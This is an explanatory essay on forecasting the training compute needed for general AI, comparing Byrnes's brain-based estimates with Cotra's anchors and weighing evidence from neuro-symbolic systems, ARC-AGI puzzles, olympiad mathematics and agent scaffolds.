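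In December 2025 Byrnes added a real example to a later post. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to emulate it perfectly on a PC struggled to do so in real time at 3 gigahertz, 1,000 times the clock speed. In the 1990s people had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using emulators that skipped details and needed occasional patches. Knowing which details to skip reduced the required clock speed by a factor of about 120. The emulators' programmers could see at once whether a game still worked, but nobody yet knows which details of a neuron's behaviour a programmer could leave out. The example therefore makes a large reduction in computing requirements plausible for a brain but doesn't indicate its size.

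### Running it on one gaming PC

Byrnes estimated the compute needed to run AGI in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He considered a system that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and allowed three years of improvement after the method becomes widely known. He gave a 75 percent chance that one January 2023 gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run such a system at human speed, and an 85 percent chance that a high-end gaming PC of 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

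His estimate adjusts one by Joe Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. One of Carlsmith's methods counts the electrical spikes that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons, and multiplies that number by the computation each spike might require.

| Quantity | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
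|---|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses per second | 10^13 to 10^15 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^13 to 10^14 |

Byrnes lowers the figure in the first row because he thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better count than 10^15, and he traces the higher count to an unexplained number in a talk. He lowers the second partly because one account of what synapses do in the cortex reduces to a few simple logical operations. He would then divide by perhaps another 100 because the algorithm would be written directly, though he admits that he gives no justification for that number. For these reasons, he calls 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. An RTX 4090 does slightly less, at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

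Other people's guesses are both much higher and much lower than Byrnes's. The median of 108 forecasters on the website Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, for a test that Byrnes considers much easier than his own. Yudkowsky has said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got general intelligence running on a home computer from 1995, after a hundred or a thousand years of work. He thought a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either remark. He doubts the second because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and the knowledge a person needs probably wouldn't fit in that.

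Memory is the weaker part of Byrnes's case. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so storing even one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a graphics card holds. Byrnes argues that the useful information is far smaller. He thinks about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model also has, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He guesses that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and still hold 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. By that estimate, a tenth of the cortex holds one gigabyte and the whole cortex holds ten. An RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all ten 100 times a second.

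Byrnes suggests that a brain might use a thousand synapses for every bit because synapses do calculations as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. In the visual cortex, for example, hundreds of thousands of small patches probably each learn to detect edges separately, whereas a convolutional network learns one filter and applies it across the whole image.

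Byrnes added two corrections in June 2024. He raised his ceiling from 10 gigabytes to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word, which might take three gigabytes on its own. He also conceded that he had blurred the difference between what a system has usefully stored and the capacity it needs to learn, since a good learner may have to keep track of a vast number of hypotheses that turn out to be false. He left the 75 and 85 percent figures unchanged. However, a 100-gigabyte system would not fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090, and the card could read through it only about ten times a second.

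Jacob Cannell, who has made his own brain-based forecasts, argued this further in the comments. A graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies dense grids of numbers, but the brain's connections are sparse. Filling the gaps with zeros would raise the requirement to about 10^17 FLOP/s. Without the zeros, the card would spend its time waiting for data, and the job would take about 100 cards. Cannell also argued that a circuit cannot be both compact and quick to run, so Byrnes could not shrink the memory without increasing the computation.

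Byrnes answered that if brains use more memory to reduce computation, they should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. He estimated that a moment's thought in the brain's language areas takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP, and that a comparable pass through GPT-3 takes a tenth of that. Cannell estimated that the two take roughly the same amount. Neither result shows the large advantage for the brain that the trade-off would predict, but the comparison depends on guessing how much of GPT-3's computation corresponds to one human thought. Cannell's case is stronger on I/O limits, which are easier to check, so 100 cards is a more cautious estimate than one.

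### Training compared with running

It takes about 20 times as much brain activity for a newborn to become a competent engineer at age 20 as it does for that engineer to work for a year. Karnofsky, apparently extrapolating from language models, suggested that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no great explanation for this gap of about seven orders of magnitude, other than that the algorithms are different.

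The researcher Carl Shulman has offered another explanation. According to the scaling laws for language models, a network as large as the brain should be trained on millions of years of experience, but early humans died long before that, so evolution could only produce undertrained brains. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts it is most of the explanation, partly because people often stop improving at a skill long before they run out of time to practise.

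Training on twenty years of experience at 10^14 FLOP/s takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If training instead took 300 million times the compute of running the algorithm for one year, it would need about 10^30 FLOP, which is close to Cotra's short-horizon anchor. Most of the saving Byrnes expects therefore comes from learning with as little experience as a child, and the efficiency of his code matters much less.

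A low compute total doesn't guarantee a quick training run. One RTX 4090 would need about 24 years for 6 × 10^22 FLOP. More cards would help only if copies of the system could learn different things at once and then pool what they learned. A commenter on the 2021 post saw no reason why they couldn't, since animals have never been able to split and merge and so aren't evidence that it's impossible. Byrnes was cautiously optimistic, but noted that some lessons have to come in order, such as multiplication before exponentiation. He also allowed three to six years for engineers to turn a researcher's rough code into an industrial system, based on the roughly seven years deep learning took to go from AlexNet to GPT-2.

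### How much did evolution write?

All these figures rest on an analogy between the genome and source code. Byrnes compares a lifetime of learning to a training run, and evolution to the engineers who wrote the program. On this view, Cotra's evolution anchor estimates the wrong thing, because engineers who understand what they are building don't have to repeat the search that first produced it. The genome also limits how long the program can be. It holds about 750 megabytes, which has to specify the rest of the body too, and it changed rather little between our common ancestors with chimpanzees and humans who could build rockets.

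The limit is loose, since 750 megabytes of code is 15 million lines at 50 characters a line. A program's length is also a poor guide to how hard it is to find. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to test small changes on whole animals, and may have tuned the cortex in ways that no engineer would think of.

Byrnes replies that evolution put most of its detail into the steering part of the brain. He accepts that the learning part has some fine-tuned complexity in its wiring plan and settings, but he thinks a small team could pin it down by trial and error. Asterisk cites some support from a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if the cortex runs a general algorithm and the older regions contain many special-purpose circuits. However, the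 number of cell types is an indirect measure of design complexity, because a few types can form very intricate wiring.

The evidence from vision is more mixed. Animals that have never seen anything still have neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. This could be innate knowledge, but it may also be learned from waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina before the eyes open, since the cortex develops badly without them. Evolution seems to have supplied practice data as well as a learning rule. An engineer could probably write a program to generate such data, but would first have to know that the system needed it.

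Byrnes agrees that his argument would no longer apply if the algorithm were what he calls "a nightmarishly-complicated Rube-Goldberg-machine". People would then have to find it by automated search, and the compute needed would be much less certain. The lifetime figure would leave out that search, which could take more compute than anything else.

### If training is so cheap, why has nobody done it?

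Cotra objects that some company would already have built such a cheap system. Byrnes replies that people can't use an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. Cotra also thought the lifetime anchor would require a network that used far less computation than the brain and could learn from examples lasting only a few seconds. Byrnes answers that scaling laws for deep networks needn't apply to a different kind of learner.

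Since then, compute on this scale has become common. Epoch AI counted 11 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024, nearly half of them with downloadable weights. Cotra's objection is therefore now very strong against anyone who thinks existing methods could do the job with 10^24 FLOP. It is much weaker against Byrnes, who never thought they could. The drawback of his reply is that if an idea is missing, we can't use a forecast of falling hardware prices to predict when someone will have it.

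By 2025 Byrnes was arguing for most of what he had only assumed in 2021. He expected that language models would never reach superintelligence and that a brain-like successor would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. He estimated that training it would take a thousandth of the compute that the leading language models had used in 2022, which is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. He argued that a valuable idea can stay undiscovered, citing the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved despite a million-dollar prize. The comparison explains how researchers could have missed a learning algorithm, but it is not evidence that a short one exists. His case for needing a different algorithm also depends on his 2023 claim that the main thing people have and language models lack is the ability to work out how to do something new. If language models become able to do that reliably,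 his case gets weaker.

Byrnes repeated in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the new kind of system would need very little compute to get from a random starting state to general intelligence. Most of that post is about how slowly he thinks language models have improved. Apart from the Transformer, the architecture they have used since about 2018, he credits better learning algorithms with less than a tenfold gain in training efficiency, or about 30 percent a year. He thinks much of the usual estimate of threefold a year is an artefact, because the Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale, so building bigger models can look like a stream of new discoveries. Cotra expected a rate of about 30 percent a year, which would let a hybrid keep its advantage for much longer. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, and his figure leaves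 out gains from better data, which also reduce the compute needed for a given result.

### What the largest training runs test

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime and half of the 10^27 that Cotra got by multiplying the lifetime figure by 1,000. A run of 10^27 FLOP was already feasible. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do the work of about 70 GPT-4 runs in 90 to 100 days. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the total is about 1.4 × 10^27.

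Developers have trained ordinary deep learning systems with more than 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime, many times without causing a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. That much compute is therefore not enough to make ordinary deep learning transformative.

Cotra's final median for the lifetime anchor was 10^28 FLOP using 2020 methods, so whether training runs have passed it depends on how fast algorithms have improved since then. If they improved threefold each year, as Astral Codex Ten reports, Grok 4's training in 2025 was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, ten times the median. If they improved by 30 percent a year, which is Byrnes's figure, it was equivalent to only about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is below the median. Her range was wide enough that passing the median would weaken the anchor without refuting it.

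These runs show that hardware is no longer the obstacle, even by Byrnes's critics' estimates. Cannell's 10^17 FLOP/s for a billion seconds is 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the compute xAI used for Grok 4. But none of the runs used the algorithm Byrnes has in mind, so we can't tell from them whether 10^24 FLOP would be enough for it.

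## The case for built-in concepts, symbols and programs

Byrnes would have people write a learning algorithm and a set of drives, then let the system learn that the world contains objects. Other researchers would build in some of that knowledge too. Gary Marcus, François Chollet, and Brenden Lake and Joshua Tenenbaum with their colleagues argue in different ways that a few very general ideas take a huge number of examples to learn but little effort to build in. These ideas include objects, causes, goals, variables that can stand for anything, and small reusable programs. Psychologists call part of this list core knowledge, meaning the ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals that people seem to have from infancy. A neuro-symbolic system combines explicit symbols or programs with a neural network.

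Lake, Tenenbaum and colleagues make the case with the video game Frostbite in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). They conjecture that a competent human player could switch to a new goal, such as losing on purpose, with little or no further practice, because the player knows how the game works and can use that knowledge to plan. DQN, a deep network from 2015 that learned Atari games by trial and error, had learned only which actions tended to score well on which screens, so it would have to be retrained for a new goal.

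In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet uses sorting to show where a program works better than a network. A network needs a massive number of examples to learn to sort five numbers, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to learn again for lists of ten. A sorting program takes a few lines and works on a list of any length. But a small network is better at recognising handwritten digits, where thousands of lines of hand-written rules might get 90 percent right. Chollet therefore wants to combine the two, with a computer searching for short programs that fit the examples and a network suggesting where to search. He doesn't want people to write those programs forever, and expects later systems to learn both parts with little human involvement. His argument is therefore mostly about the form knowledge should take, and less about who should supply it.

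### What a correct assumption saves

Suppose ten switches control a lamp, and a learner has to work out the wiring by watching. The switches have 1,024 possible settings. If the lamp could be either on or off in each setting, regardless of the others, there are 2^1,024 possible wirings, and seeing the lamp in 1,000 settings reveals nothing about the other 24.

Now suppose the learner assumes that a single switch controls the lamp, and that the lamp lights either only when this switch is on or only when it is off. That leaves 20 possible wirings. Each randomly chosen setting rules out about half of the wrong ones, so after ten settings the chance that any wrong wiring remains is below 2 percent.

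The assumption may be false. Suppose the lamp lights when exactly one of switches 3 and 7 is on. Each of the 20 wirings then gives the right answer half the time, so after a million examples the learner still does no better than chance. A learner that memorised all 1,024 settings would make no mistakes by then. This is a small example of Sutton's bitter lesson, and he expects the same outcome in practice. According to Scientific American, he said that adding a more hand-crafted, symbolic element to today's AI is "probably a mistake".

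A designer can get round this problem by assuming a little less. Allowing any pair of switches to work the way 3 and 7 do, or the opposite way, raises the number of possible wirings from 20 to 110. Reaching the same confidence then takes 13 examples instead of ten, because the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Needing a few more examples is much less harmful than ruling out the correct wiring, which the learner could then never find. This favours building in broad concepts such as "object" over detailed knowledge of a subject.

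A system that needs fewer examples may still need a lot of compute, however, because it has to search through possible programs. If a task needs a ten-step program in a language with 100 instructions, there are 10^20 programs of that length. Adding one instruction that does the work of three shortens the program to eight steps and cuts the search to about 10^16 programs, a reduction of more than 9,000 times. Adding 100 instructions that the task never uses makes the search 1,024 times larger instead. Chollet gives this explosive growth as the reason program search has so far produced only very short programs.

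### Learning a game in minutes

EMPA, the game-learning program that starts with 14 kinds of interaction already coded, shows the saving in data most clearly. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) tested it against 300 people and two deep learning agents on 90 simple video games.

EMPA treats each game as an unknown program in a small language for describing games. With ten kinds of object, the language allows more than 3.6 × 10^37 descriptions. Even if every observation halved the possibilities, identifying the right one would take about 125 observations. EMPA works out separately how objects move, what happens when they touch, and what ends the game, so it doesn't have to check descriptions one at a time. It deliberately brings together kinds of object that it hasn't yet observed touching. It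 then uses its most probable description as a simulator and searches for a plan that wins.

Tsividis and colleagues scored each player on how many levels it won and how few actions it took. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a standard deep learning agent, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, where the player fetches a key while dodging monsters, people and EMPA could finish within 500 actions. DDQN took 100,000 actions to win four levels and had won no more after a million.

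The team estimates the potential gain in learning efficiency at a thousandfold, but that doesn't make the hybrid factor 0.001. The score counts only actions in the game, not the computation EMPA does when it simulates possible futures before acting. EMPA also didn't have to learn from pixels. Most importantly, its designers gave it a version of the language in which the games were written, so it was like the learner who correctly assumes that one switch controls the lamp. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work as well in a world that fits its assumptions less closely, and whether a system with less built in could match it.

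AXIOM, an agent from the company VERSES, relaxed some of these conditions in 2025. Its designers built in the idea that scenes consist of objects that move and interact, but AXIOM had to find the objects in the pixels. It learned each of a set of simple games within 10,000 steps. VERSES made the games for this test, so they also suited the built-in assumptions.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games launched in March 2026, is a harder test because nobody tells the player the rules, the goal or even which coloured squares form an object. Its score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need on their first attempt. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. This procedure, together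 with a second attempt at the games that went badly, raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games from 13 percent to 95 percent. The procedure resembles EMPA's, except that the model identified the objects itself and wrote the rules from scratch.

By September a newer model needed less help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9 percent for about $19,000, using an interface that preserved the model's reasoning between moves. Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It represented the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Lake and Tenenbaum's group therefore has good support for the claim that explicit models of a game help a player learn quickly. The case for having people build in the concepts is weaker, because Astra arrived at its own, although it first needed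 a very expensive general training run that EMPA did not.

### Puzzles with a handful of examples

Chollet designed the original ARC-AGI puzzles so that memorising earlier ones would not help. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and must apply the same change to a new grid. The change follows a different rule in every puzzle, but the rules use only core knowledge, such as movement, counting and sameness. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

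For years the puzzles seemed to support his argument. He reports that basic language models grew by a factor of about 50,000 between 2019 and 2025, while their score on the original set rose from zero to around 10 percent. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent by reasoning at length, at about $200 per puzzle, and 88 percent at more than $20,000 per puzzle.

Very small networks then got respectable scores with very little compute. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad, updates the scratchpad several times, revises the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It scored 45 percent on the original ARC-AGI puzzles and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of most language models of the time.

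The model's history is a reason to be cautious about hand design. The model simplifies an earlier one that used two networks running at different speeds, which its designers justified by comparison with the brain. An independent analysis found that the two-speed structure added only about three percentage points, and that most of the gain came from repeatedly correcting the answer. When Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the two-speed structure and changed the training method, accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles rose from 55 to 87 percent. Putting the second network back lowered it to 82 percent.

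Even the loop may be unnecessary at this level of performance. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small, fairly ordinary transformer that matches the recursive networks after an hour and a half of training on one gaming card. If the card ran at full speed, the training took about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's estimate for a human upbringing. Training on the puzzles themselves makes this possible, but the finished network can do nothing else.

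Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program that uses no neural networks. For each ARC puzzle, AlexNot looks for a short program that reproduces the example grids with few errors. It improves its candidates by evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern matchers for core knowledge. It solved 13 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with 30 seconds of ordinary processor time, costing $0.000035, per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of that year's contest, a neural network, scored 24 percent at $0.20 a puzzle, over 5,000 times the price. The two systems combined scored 31.5 percent, so AlexNot's hand-written search solved some puzzles that the network missed.

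The best systems of late 2026 score far higher and use much more compute. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the contest's hardware. Several copies of the model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another revises their answers. The best run took twelve hours on four graphics cards. If it covered the 240 puzzles that Case and Danger mention, it used about 12 minutes of card time per puzzle. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's contest with a score of 91 percent. According to ARC Prize, general models did slightly better.

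| System | Design | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Published size or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | Small network that corrects its answer | 45% | 8% | 7 million parameters |
| Vakde's transformer | Small, nearly standard network | 44% | 7% | 67 cents for the ARC-AGI-1 run |
| AlexNot | Program search, no neural network | – | 13% | $0.000035 per puzzle |
| 2025 contest winner | Neural network | – | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
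| Frieder's agents | Language model that writes and tests programs | – | 87% | 48 graphics-card hours per run |
| GPT-6.2 | General language model | 98.5% | 95.8% | – |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little, but the large ones are clear. Built-in concepts and program search achieved a modest score with a tiny fraction of the usual compute. Nobody has shown that the same approach can reach 90 percent with any amount of compute unless a large learned model chooses which programs to try. The hybrid factor here was very small at low ability, and it can't be calculated at high ability because there is no comparable system.

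### Planning for robots

A robot planning experiment comes close to measuring a training factor. In February 2026, Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, at Tufts University, compared a neuro-symbolic robot with vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and directly produce the robot's movements. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of pieces from one place to another, one piece at a time, without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. The neuro-symbolic robot used neural networks for perception and a symbolic planner to choose the moves.

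Marcus reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the hybrid succeeded 95 percent of the time with three blocks, compared with 34 percent for the best vision-language-action model. With four blocks, which none of the systems had trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78 percent of the time and the others never finished. Training the hybrid also took nearly two orders of magnitude less energy.

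Three blocks need at least seven moves and four blocks need 15. If errors on each move were independent, a 34 percent success rate over seven moves would imply about 10 percent over 15. Accumulated errors could explain much, but perhaps not all, of the sharp drop in success. The learned models may also have learned the three-block sequence without learning the rule behind it.

Energy is only a rough guide to FLOP, but a training factor of about 0.01 is plausible for this task, and the hybrid also performed better. The task suits a planner about as well as any could, since its rules fit in a sentence and never change. Marcus points out that the system was built for this task, and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each task needs.

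Gains look smaller when the hand-written part does less. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves movement to a vision-language-action model and adds a component that splits each instruction into simple steps and tracks which one the robot has reached. Success on a standard set of manipulation tasks rose from 71 to 76.5 percent, and on a real robot from 40 to 60 percent. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which explicit rules define when each action is possible and a search procedure finds the plan. With this design, open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters did substantially better than larger models that chose actions directly from images, and they generated less text. This is evidence that the design reduces both the model size needed and the compute used to run the model, but someone first had to write the rules for every action.

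### Olympiad mathematics

For several years, researchers have tested both kinds of system on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In January 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Its hand-written engine deduces everything that follows from a diagram. When the engine gets stuck, a small language model suggests an extra point or line to draw, and the engine tries again. The engine solved 14 of the problems alone and 18 with hand-written hints about what to draw, so replacing those hints with the language model added seven.

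The engine also used its built-in rules to produce the training data, since no supply of human proofs existed. This took substantial computation. DeepMind ran the engine on 100,000 processors for three days, or 7.2 million processor-hours, to make about 100 million practice theorems with proofs. The language model had only 151 million parameters, and a version trained on a fifth of the data still solved 21 problems.

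In July 2024 DeepMind combined an improved AlphaGeometry with AlphaProof and scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof learns to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The hand-written part is a checker for mathematics in general and contains very little guidance on how to solve problems. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. The combined system improved on earlier results across several branches of mathematics, but it used a lot of compute at run time.

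Geometry turned out to need much less learning than AlphaGeometry used. Within a few months, researchers combined a similar deduction engine with an algebraic method from the 1970s and solved 21 of the same 30 problems on a laptop, without a neural network. In late 2025 a program called HAGeo solved 28, using ordinary processors and hand-written rules for choosing what to draw. Drawing extra points at random was enough to reach silver-medal standard. For these problems the training factor is effectively zero, the best result for hand design in this field. However, HAGeo's developers knew the benchmark, and their rules have no use outside geometry.

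In July 2025, experimental general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. These results show that a system can reach gold without a formal proof checker or a geometry engine. Neither company published how much compute its model used, so we can't tell whether the models needed more or less compute than AlphaProof.

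By 2026 olympiad problems were no longer near the limit of what AI could do. Faisal mentions an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, Anthropic's language model. These proofs are strong evidence of how capable general models are, but they don't show how much compute a more specialised design would have saved.

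### Who gets the credit when a model runs code?

Marcus thinks the leading AI systems already combine neural networks with symbolic methods, as he has advocated. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, owes its success to this neuro-symbolic design. Leaked source code showed a central file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, which he considers classical symbolic AI. He also considers AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry neuro-symbolic, along with any language model that runs code, because the code performs an important part of the task.

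The usual reply is that this concedes the argument. In an online discussion of *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, an earlier essay in which Marcus made a similar case, one commenter called it a surrender, writing that if giving a language model Python counts as a win for Marcus, the big AI companies had been winning since 2022. That is a little unfair, since Marcus had written in 2018 that deep learning should be one tool among many. The reply is stronger as a point about where the knowledge comes from, because Python contains nothing about the task and the model has to work out what program to write.

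The Tower of Hanoi shows how much compute a model can save by writing and running code. Marcus pointed out in *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) that Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80 percent of the time and the eight-disc version hardly ever, although a first-year student could write a program that solves it perfectly. With 20 discs, the solution has 1,048,575 moves. Suppose a model uses 10^11 FLOP for each token, or fragment of text, and needs ten tokens per move. Writing out the moves would take about 10^18 FLOP. A 300-token program that prints them without error would take the model 3 × 10^13 FLOP to write and very little to run, so writing out the moves takes about 35,000 times as much compute.

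Using Python reduces the compute needed to run the system, but the model still needs enough training to recognise the puzzle and write the program. It may reduce training somewhat indirectly, because developers no longer have to teach a network to carry out long calculations without error. Marcus is right that such a system is a hybrid, but his critics are also right that most of what makes it general was learned, and their point matters more for a forecast based on training compute.

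## The case for a general model inside hand-written software

Marcus and his critics agree that the leading AI agents combine a learned model with ordinary code, but disagree about which part deserves the credit. A more practical view is that developers will train one general model and write tools, memory and control code around it, because that is already how they get useful work out of a model. A compute forecast then depends on how much the code reduces the training the model needs.

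Developers call this code a scaffold or a harness. In a programming agent, the scaffold typically sends the model a task, the history so far and a list of available commands. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the history and calls the model again, until the model signals that the task is finished. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into six jobs: presenting observations, choosing what goes into the model's context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing state and checking results. A programmer can write most of this without knowing how to solve any particular task, whereas EMPA's designers had to know what kinds of things happen in video games.

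### A collection of services

Eric Drexler set out an early version of this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected general ability to come from a large collection of specialised services, such as translation, speech recognition and engineering design, including some that only choose and coordinate others. If no existing service could handle a request, another service would build one that could, though this would take longer and cost more. He argued that such a collection would amount to general intelligence without being a single agent.

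Drexler's main argument is an analogy with companies. A firm that runs a chemical plant needs organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering. These subjects overlap little, so different people learn them in parallel, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit. He thought the same would be true of machines. He also expected neural networks to use conventional software for jobs like physical simulation and symbolic mathematics, through interfaces at least as good as the ones people use.

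One of his examples, a translation system from 2017, supports his point about the division of labour but is a poor example of hand design, because the system learned that division during training. It contained thousands of small "expert" networks and a managing network that sent each fragment of a sentence to several of them. The experts came to specialise in different aspects of language.

Drexler found it hard to imagine what it could mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. A single language model can now translate, write programs and explain organic chemistry, so the learned part has turned out more general than he expected. The software around the model is closer to his description, since a scaffold may call the same model as planner, programmer and reviewer, and pass calculations to an ordinary program.

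He also estimated the brain's processing rate himself. Recognising images at ten frames a second took about 10^10 FLOP/s, and he guessed that comparable work takes about a thousandth of the brain's capacity, so the whole brain would be equivalent to about 10^13 FLOP/s. Similar comparisons for speech, translation and robot vision gave a range of 10^12 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which is lower than Cotra's 10^15 and overlaps with Byrnes's range. The weakest step is the guess about how much of the brain each task uses.

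Drexler thought even expensive training would matter little in practice, because developers could train narrow abilities in parallel and spread the cost over any number of copies. But how soon somebody can first build a system depends on the whole training cost, even if it is later spread over many copies.

### Measuring an improvement in training compute

To include a scaffold in a compute forecast, forecasters have to convert the improvement in score into an amount of compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) did this with the "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from some other change. If a model trained with compute C does as well with a scaffold as a model trained with C′ does without one, the gain is C′/C. The training hybrid factor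 at that score is the inverse, so a gain of 5 means a factor of 0.2.

One example is a verifier, a model that picks the best of many proposed answers to a maths problem. Developers had trained verifiers by checking only whether the final answer was right. When people checked each step of the reasoning instead, the score rose by 8 percentage points. With the older method, using about 200 times the training compute had raised the score from 52 to 72 percent. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, gaining 8 of those 20 points takes about 8 times the compute (200^(8/20)).

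The answer depends heavily on how steeply benchmark scores rise with training compute. If 200 times the compute had added only 10 points, the same 8-point improvement would count as a gain of 200^(8/10), or about 69. A large gain can therefore mean that the new method is very good, or that extra training hardly helps on that benchmark. The measure also leaves out human work. People labelled 800,000 steps of reasoning for this verifier, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds a step.

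### The 2023 estimates

Davidson and colleagues surveyed five kinds of improvement that developers can make after the main training run. They can give the model tools, change its prompt, build a scaffold, choose among several answers, or train it a little more on better data.

| Improvement | Kind | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training | Running compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
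| Toolformer, which uses a calculator, search engine and other tools | Tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS, which searches over possible actions | Scaffold | Over 10 in programming | None | 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Choice of answer | Over 26 in maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
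| Training on coding puzzles the model wrote | Data | Over 22 in programming | 0.04% | Unchanged |

In a summary with the same title, Epoch AI gave the main result as gains equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, for less than 1 percent of the training cost. Taken at face value, that is a training hybrid factor between 0.05 and 0.2. But the survey includes improvements that are mostly extra learning, such as training on better data, so the range doesn't show the effect of hand-written software alone. The 1 percent figure also covers only the one-off cost of the improvements.

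LATS shows how much the compute needed to run a scaffold can matter. On short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with this scaffold did better than GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt, though Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train (2 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 2 × 10^24). The scaffold calls the model twice for each of five options at each of up to eight steps, so one answer can take 80 calls. If an ordinary GPT-3.5 answer takes 10^14 FLOP and a GPT-4 answer takes three times that, an 80-call answer uses 7.7 × 10^15 FLOP more than a GPT-4 answer. After about 2.3 billion answers, this extra compute would cancel out the compute saved in training.

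LATS had an estimated gain of about 400 on a question-answering benchmark. It scored 39 points higher than an earlier agent, while GPT-4 scored only 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, so the estimate extends a line through those two models far beyond both. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain.

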